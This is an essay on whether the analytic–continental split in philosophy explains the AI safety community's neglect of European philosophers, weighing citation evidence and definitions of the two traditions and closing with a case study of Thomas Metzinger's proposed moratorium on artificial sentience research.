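# Does the analytic–continental split explain AI safety's isolation from European philosophy?

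## The explanation and what would count against it

The AI safety research community tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. Much of its work is on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, were among the academics who later brought the subject into universities.

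Two neighbouring communities supplied many of AI safety's people and much of its money. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, and its donors funded much of the field. According to *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, a critical essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, two Oxford philosophers first formulated it as an application of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. The rationalist community is the circle around the forum LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area from which much early AI safety work came. The two communities overlap, and critics often merge them. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, the economist Glen Weyl (2021) admits that he had merged them, and describes the rationalists as readers of a cluster of blogs, associated with effective altruism but distinct from it.

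Analytic philosophy is the tradition descending from Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore. It dominates English-speaking departments, is common across Europe, and has a reputation for explicit argument and logic. Outsiders coined the label "continental philosophy" for a mixed group of mainly German and French traditions, including phenomenology (the study of lived experience), critical theory (the social criticism of the Frankfurt School) and post-structuralism (the French movement associated with Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida). European philosophy is philosophy done on the European continent in any tradition, so it includes analytic work such as that of Frege, who taught in Jena.

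As AI safety developed, its researchers had little contact with philosophers in continental Europe, although some of these philosophers had worked on similar questions. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, for example, argued in 1979 that technology now allowed humanity to destroy itself, and that the forces driving technology tended to escape individuals' control. Both ideas are widespread in AI safety. A common explanation for the lack of contact is that the two groups belong to different philosophical traditions.

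### The four premises

The split explanation holds that the analytic–continental split is the main reason for AI safety's isolation from European philosophy. Its premises are these:

1. AI safety is isolated from European philosophy.
2. AI safety belongs to the analytic side.
3. European thought about technology belongs to the continental side.
4. Difference of tradition, more than anything correlated with it, prevents uptake.

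Uptake means that AI safety writers use a philosopher's work, as shown by citation, discussion, invitation or joint work. The causal claim depends entirely on premise 4. Someone could accept that AI safety is analytic, that the European philosophers are continental and that the two groups ignore each other, and still think that money or language keeps them apart.

Premise 1 is also broader than premise 3. It covers all European philosophy, while premise 3 covers only thought about technology. A logician in Munich or an ethicist in Stockholm falls under premise 1 but not premise 3. If AI safety ignores such people too, the split cannot be the reason.

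The biographies of central authors offer some support for premise 2. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists conventional accounts of existential catastrophe from AI, which I use as a rough guide to the canon. The list includes work by Yudkowsky, Roman Yampolskiy, Bostrom, Joe Carlsmith, Toby Ord, Holden Karnofsky, Yoshua Bengio and others. Bostrom, Carlsmith and Ord have doctorates in philosophy from analytic departments. Yampolskiy and Bengio are computer scientists, Karnofsky is a grant-maker and Yudkowsky is self-taught. Joshua Schuster, a critic of the field, writes on the website of CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, that Bostrom's work rests on a narrow set of principles, chiefly utilitarian maximisation, probabilistic scenario planning and transhumanism.

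Weyl (2019) gave an early statement of something close to the whole explanation in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*. He described a form of technocracy that combines analytic philosophy, economic theory, computing power and large-scale statistics, and he counted the rationalists, effective altruism and AI alignment among its more extreme examples. Analytic philosophy is one of four ingredients here. If economics or computer science did most to shape the field's habits, premise 2 could be true but explain little.

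Other observers give reasons to doubt that "analytic" is the right word. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* portrays the commenters on LessWrong and its sister blog Slate Star Codex as mostly science-focused and suspicious of the humanities. People with that outlook would ignore Martin Heidegger without having chosen a side in philosophy, and they might ignore most analytic philosophers too. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, goes further. Its author studied the French tradition at college and now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. The author finds that much of the agent foundations literature reads like French theory, because it argues through a series of metaphors with an ill-defined link to reality. Commenters disputed the comparison and named researchers who write concisely and formally, so the post should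 be read as one informed reader's impression.

Premise 3 draws on a familiar list of names. *Philosophy of Technology* (Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues, 2026), the survey article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names Heidegger, Günther Anders, Arnold Gehlen, Herbert Marcuse, Jürgen Habermas, Jonas and the French lawyer Jacques Ellul among the twentieth century's critics of technology. But it also describes an analytic philosophy of technology, established since the 1960s and close to engineering, and denies that the division between this approach and the critics' approach matches the one between analytic and continental philosophy. So premise 3 describes, at most, the best-known authors.

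Testimony on premise 4 is mixed. The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Calamity Theory* (2021), report finding no interview or essay in the field of existential risk that discusses what "existential" means, despite more than a century of existential philosophy. They do not accept the rift between the traditions as an explanation, because a project that calls itself interdisciplinary ought to examine its central concept. That is a good reason to think the omission is a fault, but a weaker reason to think the rift did not cause it, since people who ought to read across a divide often fail to.

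A remark by Scott Alexander, a leading rationalist and the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, favours premise 4. In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* he accused Weyl of attacking a fictional version of the rationalists. An index to his later blog includes, under *Continental philosophy*, an exchange about Weyl's complaint that effective altruists privilege their own methods over the humanities and continental philosophy. Alexander asked whether such phrases weren't usually code for queer theory, postcolonial theory and postmodernism. He was reacting to the label before any particular book came up, as premise 4 would lead one to expect, though this is a single polemical aside.

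### Unread, uncited or without influence

AI safety could be isolated from European philosophy in at least three ways. AI safety writers may not have read a philosopher's work. They may have read it, and perhaps borrowed from it, without citing it. Or they may cite it without being influenced by it, so that deleting the citation would leave the argument unchanged. These probably have different causes. Language barriers and separate social circles tend to leave work unread. Ideas about which sources are respectable can keep writers from citing what they have read, which is closer to what people mean when they blame the analytic–continental split.

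All three conditions can occur on one web page. The LessWrong post on agent foundations discusses Jacques Lacan at length, reproduces his diagrams and formulas, and treats him as a warning against borrowed rigour. A citation count would still include the post as evidence of French psychoanalysis's influence. The author's college reading presumably also influenced earlier work that shows no trace of it. One commenter agreed with the author on almost everything else but set aside the comparison with continental philosophy because it was new to him.

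This is why counting references is a crude test. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which measures the distance between two research communities, rejects citations as noisy and imperfect signals of intellectual reception and uses co-authorship instead. Co-authorship is a stricter sign of engagement, but it can't measure engagement with dead philosophers such as Heidegger and Anders. For them, citation remains the obvious place to start, and philosophers have used it for similar purposes. Chi and Conix, whose work is cited in *A Computational Analysis and Visualization of In-Text Reference Networks Across Philosophical Texts* (2025), used formal references to measure how isolated texts are from one another. Nobody appears to have published such a count for AI safety and European philosophers.

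The available evidence consists of spot checks on individual texts. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), one of the standard statements of the case for worry, takes its definition of existential catastrophe from Ord. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel asks which moral principles AI should follow and bases his answer mainly on the American philosopher John Rawls, while also drawing on Amartya Sen. He does cite Europeans, using an impossibility theorem by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and ethical principles from a group led by the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. He also traces the paradoxes of voting to Condorcet, who died in 1794, long before anyone spoke of an analytic–continental split.

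The most telling of these texts is Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and the state step by step, through competitive pressure and without any AI plotting to seize power. The "Philosophy" part of its literature review discusses three authors: Bostrom, Scott Alexander and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The paper approaches technological determinism, the old idea that technology develops by its own logic, through a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Its list of disciplines that a solution will probably need includes sociology, anthropology, cultural studies and several others, but not philosophy. The literature review does not mention Ellul or Jonas, and since both worried about something very similar, irrelevance can hardly explain the omission.

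Two reading lists for newcomers to AI safety cannot show that the field selects philosophers by tradition, because they omit analytic philosophers such as Rawls as well as continental ones such as Heidegger. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, offers 67 resources. Its "key descriptions of the alignment problem" are by Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Carlsmith. The list includes no continental philosophers, but it includes hardly any other philosophers either, since most entries are courses, fellowships, organisations and advice on engineering. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of MAIA, an alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has units ranging from machine learning through deception and interpretability to tort law, but none on philosophy.

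The direct evidence for premise 1 is thin, consisting of a few texts chosen for their prominence and the testimony of critics who searched one literature for signs of the other. It also lacks a baseline. Transformer describes AI safety as keeping its distance from academic research in general, and if the field neglects most outsiders, its neglect of European ones needs no special explanation. The isolation also seems to be mainly one-way, since Europeans do read AI safety work. Franssen and colleagues cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky on whether moral machines are desirable, and a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that scrutinises automated decisions, discusses arguments about superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. Premise 1 therefore holds only as a claim about what people in AI safety read, with moderate confidence for the famous critics of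 technology and much less for European philosophers at large.

### What the explanation predicts

People typically contrast an analytic philosopher at Oxford or Princeton, whom AI safety researchers read, with a phenomenologist in Paris, whom they don't. These examples can't show whether tradition or location explains the difference, because the philosophers differ in both. The informative cases are analytic philosophers who work on the European continent and continental philosophers who work elsewhere. The table compares the split explanation with a simple alternative, that AI safety researchers overlook philosophers on the European continent because of their location.

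| | Works on the European continent | Works in America |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic philosopher** | Split explanation: uptake. Location: no uptake. | Both: uptake. |
| **Continental philosopher** | Both: no uptake. | Split explanation: no uptake. Location: uptake. |

Location here means place of work. Classifying people by birthplace would give odd results, since Bostrom is Swedish and Jonas taught in New York for two decades. A European education also doesn't determine what a person reads. In *AI Alignment is missing the most obvious thing*, Davydov describes himself as a doctor of ethics from Strasbourg and complains that alignment needs people who have read more than Bentham and Kant. He says he spent years on Aristotle, Alasdair MacIntyre, Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel. The last three made their careers largely in North America and wrote in English.

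If an analytic philosopher in Amsterdam writes papers with AI safety researchers and speaks at their workshops, then the statement that AI safety is isolated from Europe is, taken literally, false. The example still supports the split explanation, which predicted that AI safety researchers would listen to analytic Europeans. But every such philosopher also weakens premise 1. If AI safety researchers read analytic Europeans as readily as analytic Americans, the only isolation left to explain would be from continental philosophy, and the explanation would need restating in those terms.

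The predictions concern rates, and they assume that the philosophers being compared have done work of similar relevance and prominence. Most analytic philosophers write about things of no use to AI safety, and researchers in the field will never cite them. One neglected analytic philosopher in Vienna therefore proves little, and so does one celebrated phenomenologist in California. The split explanation would be hard to defend if AI safety researchers consistently ignored analytic Europeans who write about AI risk about as often as they ignore continental ones, or if they consistently took up the work of continental philosophers once those philosophers moved to America.

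Defenders of the explanation could also easily protect it from such results by reclassifying people. They could decide that a phenomenologist whom AI safety researchers admire was "really quite analytic" all along. Since the labels themselves are open to doubt, the only safeguard is to classify each philosopher by training, publications and intellectual references before checking whether AI safety researchers use their work.

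### Tradition or personal ties

Even a clear difference between the traditions would not prove premise 4. In an invented example, 100 analytic and 100 continental philosophers do work that bears on AI. Forty of the analytic philosophers and 10 of the continental philosophers have personal ties to AI safety, such as a former classmate, flatmate or colleague in the field. AI safety writers cite 60% of the philosophers they have ties with and 10% of the rest, regardless of tradition.

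| Invented figures | Analytic | Continental |
|---|---|---|
| With ties | 24 of 40 cited (60%) | 6 of 10 cited (60%) |
| Without ties | 6 of 60 cited (10%) | 9 of 90 cited (10%) |
| **All** | **30 of 100 cited** | **15 of 100 cited** |

An observer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that analytic philosophers are twice as likely to get a citation and would probably credit their style of argument. The upper rows remove that impression. Among philosophers with ties the rate is the same for both traditions, and among those without ties it is the same again. The whole gap of 15 percentage points comes from the difference in ties, multiplied by what a tie is worth:

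(0.40 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.15

The table does not refute the split explanation, because it does not show where the personal ties came from. Perhaps analytic philosophers have more of them because they go to seminars on decision theory and population ethics, which AI safety researchers also attend, while continental philosophers go to seminars on Heidegger. In that case tradition produces the ties and the ties produce the citations, so the ties are a mediator, a step through which a cause works. The split would then cause the entire gap. A student who chose phenomenology over decision theory would have lowered her chance of a citation from 30% to 15%, even though no AI safety writer held phenomenology against her.

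Personal ties are a rival cause only if they arise for reasons independent of tradition. We can see how to tell by extending the invented example so that ties form only in a few hub cities. In one version, 80 of the analytic philosophers and 20 of the continental ones live in a hub, and half of the residents in each group make ties. In another, 50 of each group live in a hub, but 80% of the analytic residents make ties, compared with 20% of the continental ones. Both versions produce 40 analytic and 10 continental philosophers with ties, and every figure in the table stays the same.

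Only a comparison of philosophers living in the same city can distinguish the two versions. If location explains the isolation, as the first version holds, analytic and continental philosophers there should be equally likely to know someone in AI safety. The second version attributes the isolation to tradition, and predicts that AI safety researchers befriend one group far more often than the other. Even if the first version is right, the split could still matter indirectly, through the job market, if analytic philosophers live in the hubs because analytic departments there hired them. The same question arises for funding, language and academic careers, since each could be an independent obstacle or a means by which the difference in tradition takes effect.

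Ties can also follow citation. An AI safety writer reads a paper, cites it, invites its author to a workshop, and the two become friends. A survey taken afterwards would show that philosophers with ties receive more citations, which could be misread as evidence that the ties came first. A tie is evidence that it contributed to the citation only if it formed earlier, for example through a shared degree course or a first meeting years before the first citation.

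## Whether "analytic" and "continental" mark a real distinction

Testing the split explanation on individual philosophers requires deciding which tradition each one belongs to. Philosophers have proposed at least six criteria: where someone works, what they believe, which methods they use, how they write, how they regard science, and how they regard the history of philosophy. Each of these six misclassifies at least one well-known philosopher.

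### Six criteria and their misfits

Of the ways to draw the distinction, geography is the easiest to reject. It would class Frege as continental, along with Rudolf Carnap, who did his early work in Vienna and Prague among the logical positivists, a group that wanted to rebuild philosophy on logic and science. It would also class Hubert Dreyfus as analytic because he taught at Berkeley, even though he drew on Heidegger to criticise AI research.

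Defining analytic philosophy by its doctrines works little better. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett defined it by the belief that we can explain thought only by explaining language. John Rawls's political philosophy doesn't rely on that belief, yet nobody calls him continental. Hanna, in *The Analytic-Continental Divide, and How to Transcend It*, attributes eight doctrines to the tradition, including materialism about the mind and the view that human thinking is a kind of computation. He allows for exceptions, but John Searle would be a large one. Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument attacks the idea that running a program could amount to understanding, yet Glock, in his 2008 survey *What is Analytic Philosophy?*, ranks him among the tradition's most uncompromising advocates.

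Formal logic is the obvious candidate for a method that analytic philosophers share, but using it as the test would exclude most of what five leading journals published between 1941 and 2010, and would include Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. *Two Quantitative Researches in the History of Philosophy*, by Bonino, Maffezioli and Tripodi, covers all the articles in those journals and reports that logic played some part in about a quarter of them. More than half of that quarter required only the preliminaries of logic. Husserl spent much of his early career defending the independence of logic from psychology.

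It is also hard to separate the two traditions by clarity of style. The British philosopher Crispin Wright once remarked that if analytic philosophy requires authors to spell out their terms, assumptions and goals, then John McDowell's *Mind and World* is not a work of analytic philosophy. Yet McDowell plainly belongs to no other tradition. Asking philosophers to classify their own style doesn't help either. *Definitions, Characterisations… “and similar things”*, a discussion of Glock's book, reports that Derrida once claimed, apparently seriously, to be an analytic philosopher.

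Defining analytic philosophy by its closeness to science would exclude the later Wittgenstein, who thought philosophy and science were different kinds of activity, and include Alain Badiou, a French system-builder who bases his account of being on set theory. Defining continental philosophy by its interest in past philosophers would include Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language. Tho's *Analytic vs Continental Philosophy* describes Brandom's work as an ambitious translation of Hegel's methods into mainstream analytic terms. Combining the criteria settles some cases but leaves others open, such as that of Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French theorist of catastrophe who uses game theory alongside the work of Jonas and Anders.

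### A method crossed with a place

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought the two labels don't form a proper classification, because "analytic" describes a method and "continental" a place. In a remark quoted by the Italian philosopher Mordacci, he said it is "like classifying cars as Japanese and front-wheel drive". A car can be both or neither. *Rethinking the Analytic/Continental Divide* (Becker and Thomson, 2019) reports that almost everyone who studies the subject now regards the dichotomy as deeply problematic.

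Williams made his fuller case in 1990, in an introduction he wrote for French readers of one of his books. The introduction later appeared in English as *Ethics, a matter of style?* (2021). He recalled an early conference between French and English-speaking philosophers at which his British colleagues kept talking about "the continentals", until the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty opened a speech with a mock apology for the insularity of "we continentals". Williams's main complaint, though, was that the labels mark no single opposition of content, interest or style. He accepted that typical works on the two sides differ, sometimes in important ways, but held that no principle underlies the differences. There had been a candidate for such a principle at the time of the conference, when analytic philosophers supposed that the study of language was the correct method for every philosophical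 problem, but most of them had given up that view by 1990.

Williams did accept that the traditions differ over utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total welfare, which had very little influence in France. Its picture of rationality is close to that of economics and decision theory, and critics such as Schuster find the same picture in AI safety. But analytic philosophers also disagree with each other about utilitarianism. Williams was one of its best-known opponents and thought the whole project of constructing ethical theories misguided. If AI safety writers favour utilitarian and decision-theoretic work, they will pass over Williams as readily as Heidegger, and an observer who looks only at Heidegger will blame the analytic–continental split.

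Simon Glendinning, author of *The Idea of Continental Philosophy*, thinks the philosophers usually called continental form no tradition of their own and are grouped together because analytic philosophers set them apart. In passages that Chase and Reynolds quote in *Analytic versus Continental* (2010), he calls the idea of a continental tradition "contentious or even perverse" but acknowledges that the gulf has real effects. He recommends working without worrying much about where the boundary lies. Chase and Reynolds are unsure about this advice because they think philosophers still understand the divide too poorly to ignore it. Tho agrees with Glendinning about the label's origin and compares continental philosophy to chop suey, a Chinese dish that exists only in America. Several central figures in continental philosophy, including Hannah Arendt, Foucault and Derrida, spent long periods at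 American universities.

If the labels pick out no shared ideas, something else must explain their survival. William Blattner, a Heidegger scholar at Georgetown University, offers a historical explanation. Early analytic philosophers such as Russell were rebelling against British followers of Hegel. In 1929 Heidegger called for an end to the dominion of logic in philosophy, which set him against the positivists, and his support for the Nazis later gave the dispute a moral side. In the United States, Catholic universities became a home for his work. As the two groups became more divided, students in each stopped reading the other's work. Blattner concludes that the division is sociological, a historical accident with no doctrine or method behind it. Hanna dates the break later, after 1945, and attributes it partly to a struggle for control of the major British and American departments as an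 older generation retired. He points out that Carnap and Heidegger took each other seriously well into the 1930s.

Glock agrees that no definition works but thinks the category of analytic philosophy is still usable. In a 2013 symposium on *What is Analytic Philosophy?*, he restated his view that family resemblance and ties of historical influence hold the movement together. Wittgenstein used the term "family resemblance" for categories such as games, where no feature is common to every member but each member shares several features with others. Glock begins with undisputed cases, such as Frege, Russell, the Vienna Circle and W. V. O. Quine, and lists features that recur among them, including formal logic, argument, clarity and an orientation towards science. Later philosophers count as analytic if they have enough of these features and acquired them from people already in the group.

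Glock's account easily accommodates McDowell's prose and the fact that Frege lived in Germany. Husserl is harder to classify, because Frege's criticism may have helped turn him against psychological accounts of logic. Christopher Pincock, a contributor to the symposium, objected that Glock had supplied only a sketch, because he justified neither his choice of features nor his judgements about who has them. The sketch is good enough to classify the trained philosophers in AI safety's canon, such as Bostrom. Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, shares their respect for argument and science, but his classification depends on how much weight one gives to reading done on one's own.

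### The case for a substantive difference

Pascal Engel, a French analytic philosopher, replied to Williams in *Analytic Philosophy and Cognitive Norms* (1999). He argued that fuzzy criteria are still criteria, and that Williams would probably have noticed the difference if he had held a teaching post in France, Germany or Italy. Engel says that analytic philosophers propose a thesis, test it against objections and counterexamples, and revise it. He says that continental philosophers approach a problem through commentary on the texts in which it appears, and name a philosopher when asked what they are working on.

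Engel argues that the difference is more than one of style, because the analytic style commits its users to a view about truth and justification that some continental authors reject. He imagines that Derrida had kept his opinions, including that nobody can cleanly separate concepts from metaphors, but had defended them with rigorous arguments and the distinctions that analytic philosophers of language use. Engel thinks Derrida could have done so only by deceiving himself. To believe something is to believe that it is true and to be prepared to justify it, and anyone who argues in the analytic manner has accepted those norms in practice.

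The argument is strongest against the followers of Nietzsche and Heidegger who distrust reason as such, and much weaker against Husserl or Sartre, who respected both norms and would count as analytic. The remaining contrast is between arguing for theses and interpreting texts, two ways of working that are common in both traditions but to different degrees.

That contrast would give premise 4 a plausible mechanism. A computer scientist can build on an explicit thesis from a philosophy paper much more easily than on a reading of Hegel. But Jonas's case suggests that other factors matter too. He condensed his ethics into a single imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life, yet *Gradual Disempowerment* still leaves him out.

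### Counting arguments, words and references

Several researchers have tried to measure the difference. Mizrahi and Dickinson, in *The Analytic-Continental Divide in Philosophical Practice*, searched 53,260 texts from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, for pairs of words that tend to signal an argument. They treated "therefore" near "necessarily" as a sign of deduction, near "probably" as a sign of induction, and near "best explain" as a sign of inference to the best explanation. They then compared the share of articles containing at least one such pair in six analytic journals with the share in six continental ones.

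| Average share of articles with a match | Analytic journals | Continental journals |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive, up to 3 words apart | 11% | 9% |
| Inductive, up to 3 words apart | 6% | 5% |
| Best explanation, up to 3 words apart | 2% | 2% |
| Deductive, up to 10 words apart | 24% | 22% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the tests compared only twelve journal averages and could easily have missed a moderate difference. The continental group also included the *Journal of Ayn Rand Studies* and *The Pluralist*, which welcomes work from every tradition. And an article with fifty arguments counted the same as an article with one. *Detection of words versus good old counting* (Hogenbirk 2023) avoided this last problem by counting every occurrence in 436 recent articles, and found more arguments in the analytic ones. The most likely reading of the two studies is that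 both sides argue, but analytic authors do it more often or signal it more openly.

Vocabulary differs too. *Accounting for the great divide* (Hobbs, 2014) used a one-million-word corpus and specialists' advice, and found that linguistic features connected with clarity distinguish analytic articles from continental ones. *An Empirical Survey of the Analytic/Continental Divide* (Lee, Barta and Chan, 2022) listed the 100 most frequent terms for each tradition, using late-2020 issues of journals that mostly describe themselves as analytic or continental. "Hegel", "history", "Nietzsche" and "Husserl" appeared only on the continental list, "reasons" only on the analytic one, and "science" on neither. The paper is a draft, and some of the continental journals also accept analytic work, but its results suggest that attitudes to history separate the traditions better than attitudes to science do.

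Citations bear more directly on uptake, since they show whom philosophers read. Maximilian Noichl used an algorithm to sort 68,152 philosophy articles into dense groups that cite the same works. One group formed around Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty, Foucault, Derrida and related thinkers, and Noichl identified it with continental philosophy. He found no analytic counterpart, because the rest of the discipline divided into specialities such as epistemology, philosophy of mind and philosophy of science.

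This result counts against Glendinning, since continental philosophers share enough reading to form a recognisable group and analytic philosophers apparently don't. It is also a problem for the split explanation. Noichl remarks that anyone who insists on a divide between the traditions should accept similar ones, such as that between epistemology and philosophy of science. AI safety writers may then ignore phenomenologists because phenomenology is a different speciality, which is also why they ignore most philosophers of biology.

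Among university departments, however, "continental" looks much more like a name for what is left over than for a single tradition. *Networks in philosophy* (Contreras Kallens, Hicks and Jennings, 2022) grouped doctoral programmes by their graduates' specialisms and by the keywords that survey respondents chose to describe them. According to *A New Topography of Philosophy* (2022), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a division into two groups produced 87 programmes with analytic traits and 40 with continental ones. A division into three fitted better on at least one measure, and separated 15 programmes in philosophy of science from the analytic group. Of the 40 continental programmes, only 15 had the expected profile of phenomenology and critical theory, while 17 specialised in historical, medieval and religious philosophy and 8 in applied ethics, feminism and politics.

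Nearly all this evidence comes from philosophy in English, so it reveals little about departments in Munich or Paris. It does supply a base rate, which arguments about AI safety's reading usually lack. Hanna cites two surveys by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, from 2009 and 2020, in which about 80% of respondents identified with the analytic tradition. If AI safety writers chose philosophers at random from that mostly British and American population, about four in five would be analytic, so a bibliography with eight analytic philosophers and two others would show no preference.

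### Whether an ill-defined distinction can be a cause

A critic could use the failed criteria to reject the split as an explanation. Dryness can explain why one match lights and another doesn't, because the first match is dry and the second is wet. But no property belongs to all analytic philosophers and to no continental ones, so the critic would conclude that "analytic" names nothing that could lead AI safety writers to read one person and ignore another. The philosopher Aaron Preston has taken this kind of scepticism furthest, suggesting that a change of interpretation could make analytic philosophy disappear. Glock thinks he overstates the case, as does the reviewer of *Analytic Philosophy: An Interpretive History* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

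The argument wrongly infers from the lack of a strict definition that there is no relevant property. Poverty, for example, shortens lives even though it has no sharp boundary. Moravec and West (2024) note in *What is ‘Western Philosophy’?* that scholars such as Glock and Preston have given up on necessary and sufficient conditions for "analytic philosophy" and turned to more pragmatic approaches. A loose cluster of habits, such as stating premises and answering objections, could easily influence what AI safety writers read if they respond to those habits.

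A bolder reply does not depend on shared habits, because people can act on a classification even if it is arbitrary. Suppose every employer in a town believes in astrology and refuses to hire Scorpios. Scorpios have no temperament in common, but people born in early November still cannot get jobs there. "Continental" could have similar effects if universities, publishers and readers treat people differently because of it.

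There is some evidence that "analytic" and "continental" mark a real distinction. Simon Critchley, whom Mizrahi and Dickinson quote, points to job advertisements for "Continentalists" and to the special pages for continental philosophy towards the back of publishers' catalogues. Ray Monk, the biographer of Wittgenstein and Russell, calls the divide arguably arbitrary in a passage in Daily Nous' *Collingwood and the Continental–Analytic Divide* (2019). But he adds that for decades a student could take a philosophy degree at a major British or American university without encountering Sartre or Derrida.

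Bonino and colleagues found signs that academic sorting can be even finer. They followed the careers of people who wrote American doctoral dissertations between 1981 and 2010, comparing 329 whose abstracts mentioned Wittgenstein with 404 whose abstracts mentioned David Lewis, Saul Kripke, Dummett or Jerry Fodor. The second group scored 35% higher on an index that combined academic rank with the standing of the department. The researchers attribute the gap partly to recruitment, but admit that the index is somewhat arbitrary and that correlation does not establish cause. Histories of analytic philosophy routinely count Wittgenstein among its founders, so the label "continental" can't explain the gap. If the researchers are right, hiring committees can penalise philosophers for an affiliation that nobody has precisely defined.

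Sorting of this kind could shape AI safety even if nobody in the field had an opinion about continental philosophy. A student might study in a department with no phenomenologists, then write about AI risk and cite the philosophy she knows. Colleagues from computer science, who have read little philosophy, take their references from her. AI safety writers may also skip a book because it is labelled "continental", which would fit Scott Alexander's suspicion that "continental philosophy" was code for something else.

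Defenders of the split explanation can therefore answer the charge of emptiness, but they are now claiming that universities sorted philosophers under two labels and that AI safety inherited the reading habits of one side. Tho argues that funding, publication and teaching do more than ideas to determine how academic philosophy develops. If he is right, much of the split's influence consists of who got posts, who met whom and who published where, which are the factors the rival explanations cite. Blattner's history raises the same difficulty because it includes politics, religion and war, any of which might have separated the two groups under other names.

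Glock's account also risks making the explanation circular. If belonging to the analytic tradition consists partly in having learned from analytic philosophers, then saying that AI safety writers neglect continental work because they are analytic comes close to saying that they neglect it because they learned from other people. Distinguishing earlier influences from later ones avoids this circularity, since what someone read as a student can explain what she cites decades later. But that explanation is about education, and it applies only to members of the field who studied philosophy.

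An experiment could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the style. AI safety researchers would read one of four versions of a short argument that technology escapes its makers' control. The text would either set out explicit premises or develop the same point through commentary on an older author, and the byline would describe the writer as either a decision theorist or a phenomenologist. Participants would then say whether they wanted to read more. If the byline made a difference, the label itself would be putting readers off. If only the style did, Engel would be closer to the truth. If neither had any effect, AI safety researchers would probably be willing to read continental philosophy, and whatever stops it from reaching them would explain why they don't.

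## Thomas Metzinger: a German philosopher inside the AI risk debate

Thomas Metzinger is a German philosopher of mind, now emeritus at the University of Mainz, who has worked with effective altruists on AI risk since at least 2015. If he counts as an analytic philosopher, we would expect AI safety writers to use his work if the analytic–continental split explains their isolation from European philosophy, and to overlook it if location does.

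Metzinger took his doctorate in 1985 in Frankfurt, the home of critical theory. But the ideas he discusses in Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), a podcast interview, come mostly from cognitive science and the analytic philosophy of mind. He praises the American philosopher Hilary Putnam for arguing in the early 1960s that a being's hardware doesn't determine whether it is a person. Metzinger's theory is that a system has a sense of self when it represents itself and can't recognise that representation as a representation. He defends the theory with definitions, necessary conditions and neuroscience, which is easily enough to make him analytic on Glock's family-resemblance account.

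Metzinger has some less typical interests. He draws on Buddhist accounts of the craving for existence, advises young researchers to meditate twice a day, and names hypothetical machines after Schopenhauer and Kant. He uses "phenomenology" constantly, but he means conscious experience, not Husserl's school. If AI safety writers had ignored him, defenders of the split explanation could have cited his use of Buddhism to classify him as continental.

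Metzinger taught his first seminar, on AI and philosophy, in 1987. He recalls a room so full that he could barely get in, and a general feeling that the subject was outrageous and had to be stopped. When he asked students in Osnabrück about machine intelligence in 1995, they thought it too obvious to be interesting. These are one person's memories, decades later, but they suggest that German philosophers created some of the early distance between themselves and AI.

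### The case for a moratorium

Metzinger's best-known proposal is a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The argument that Metzinger (2021) gave in *Artificial Suffering* runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should risk a large increase in the total amount of suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might suffer, and people could copy them quickly and in huge numbers.
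3. Science has no accepted theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. It is wrong to run an incalculable risk of this size.
5. Governments should therefore ban the research until the relevant theories improve.

About 108 billion human beings have ever lived, and Metzinger thinks conscious virtual agents could one day far outnumber humanity because they can be copied, even if they never leave Earth's computers. He compares the danger to biological evolution, which he regards as the first "explosion" of suffering on this planet, though he doesn't predict a second one. He suspects conscious machines are a long way off, but he gives this hunch little weight because scientists have misjudged how close they were to a breakthrough before, as with nuclear fission.

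Besides the ban, Metzinger wants governments to fund research on suffering, and he proposes four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be able to represent something as bad for it, such as a frustrated preference. Its self-model must also be "transparent", meaning that the system doesn't experience it as a model and so can't step back from the pain and see it as a mere representation. If engineers reliably prevented any one of these conditions, they would prevent suffering. Metzinger doesn't claim that the four together are sufficient, but he would give moral consideration to any system that met them all, in case they are.

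Metzinger's case for a ban depends heavily on his assumption that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally would also have to count the happy machines that a ban might prevent, which could be copied just as fast as suffering ones. The ban also has a large gap, because it would cover projects whose leaders want to create consciousness or don't care whether they do, but not well-meaning researchers who create it by accident. As long as nobody has a theory of consciousness, accidents may well be the greater danger. Metzinger accepts this gap because he values freedom of research and doesn't think anyone could forbid unforeseeable discoveries.

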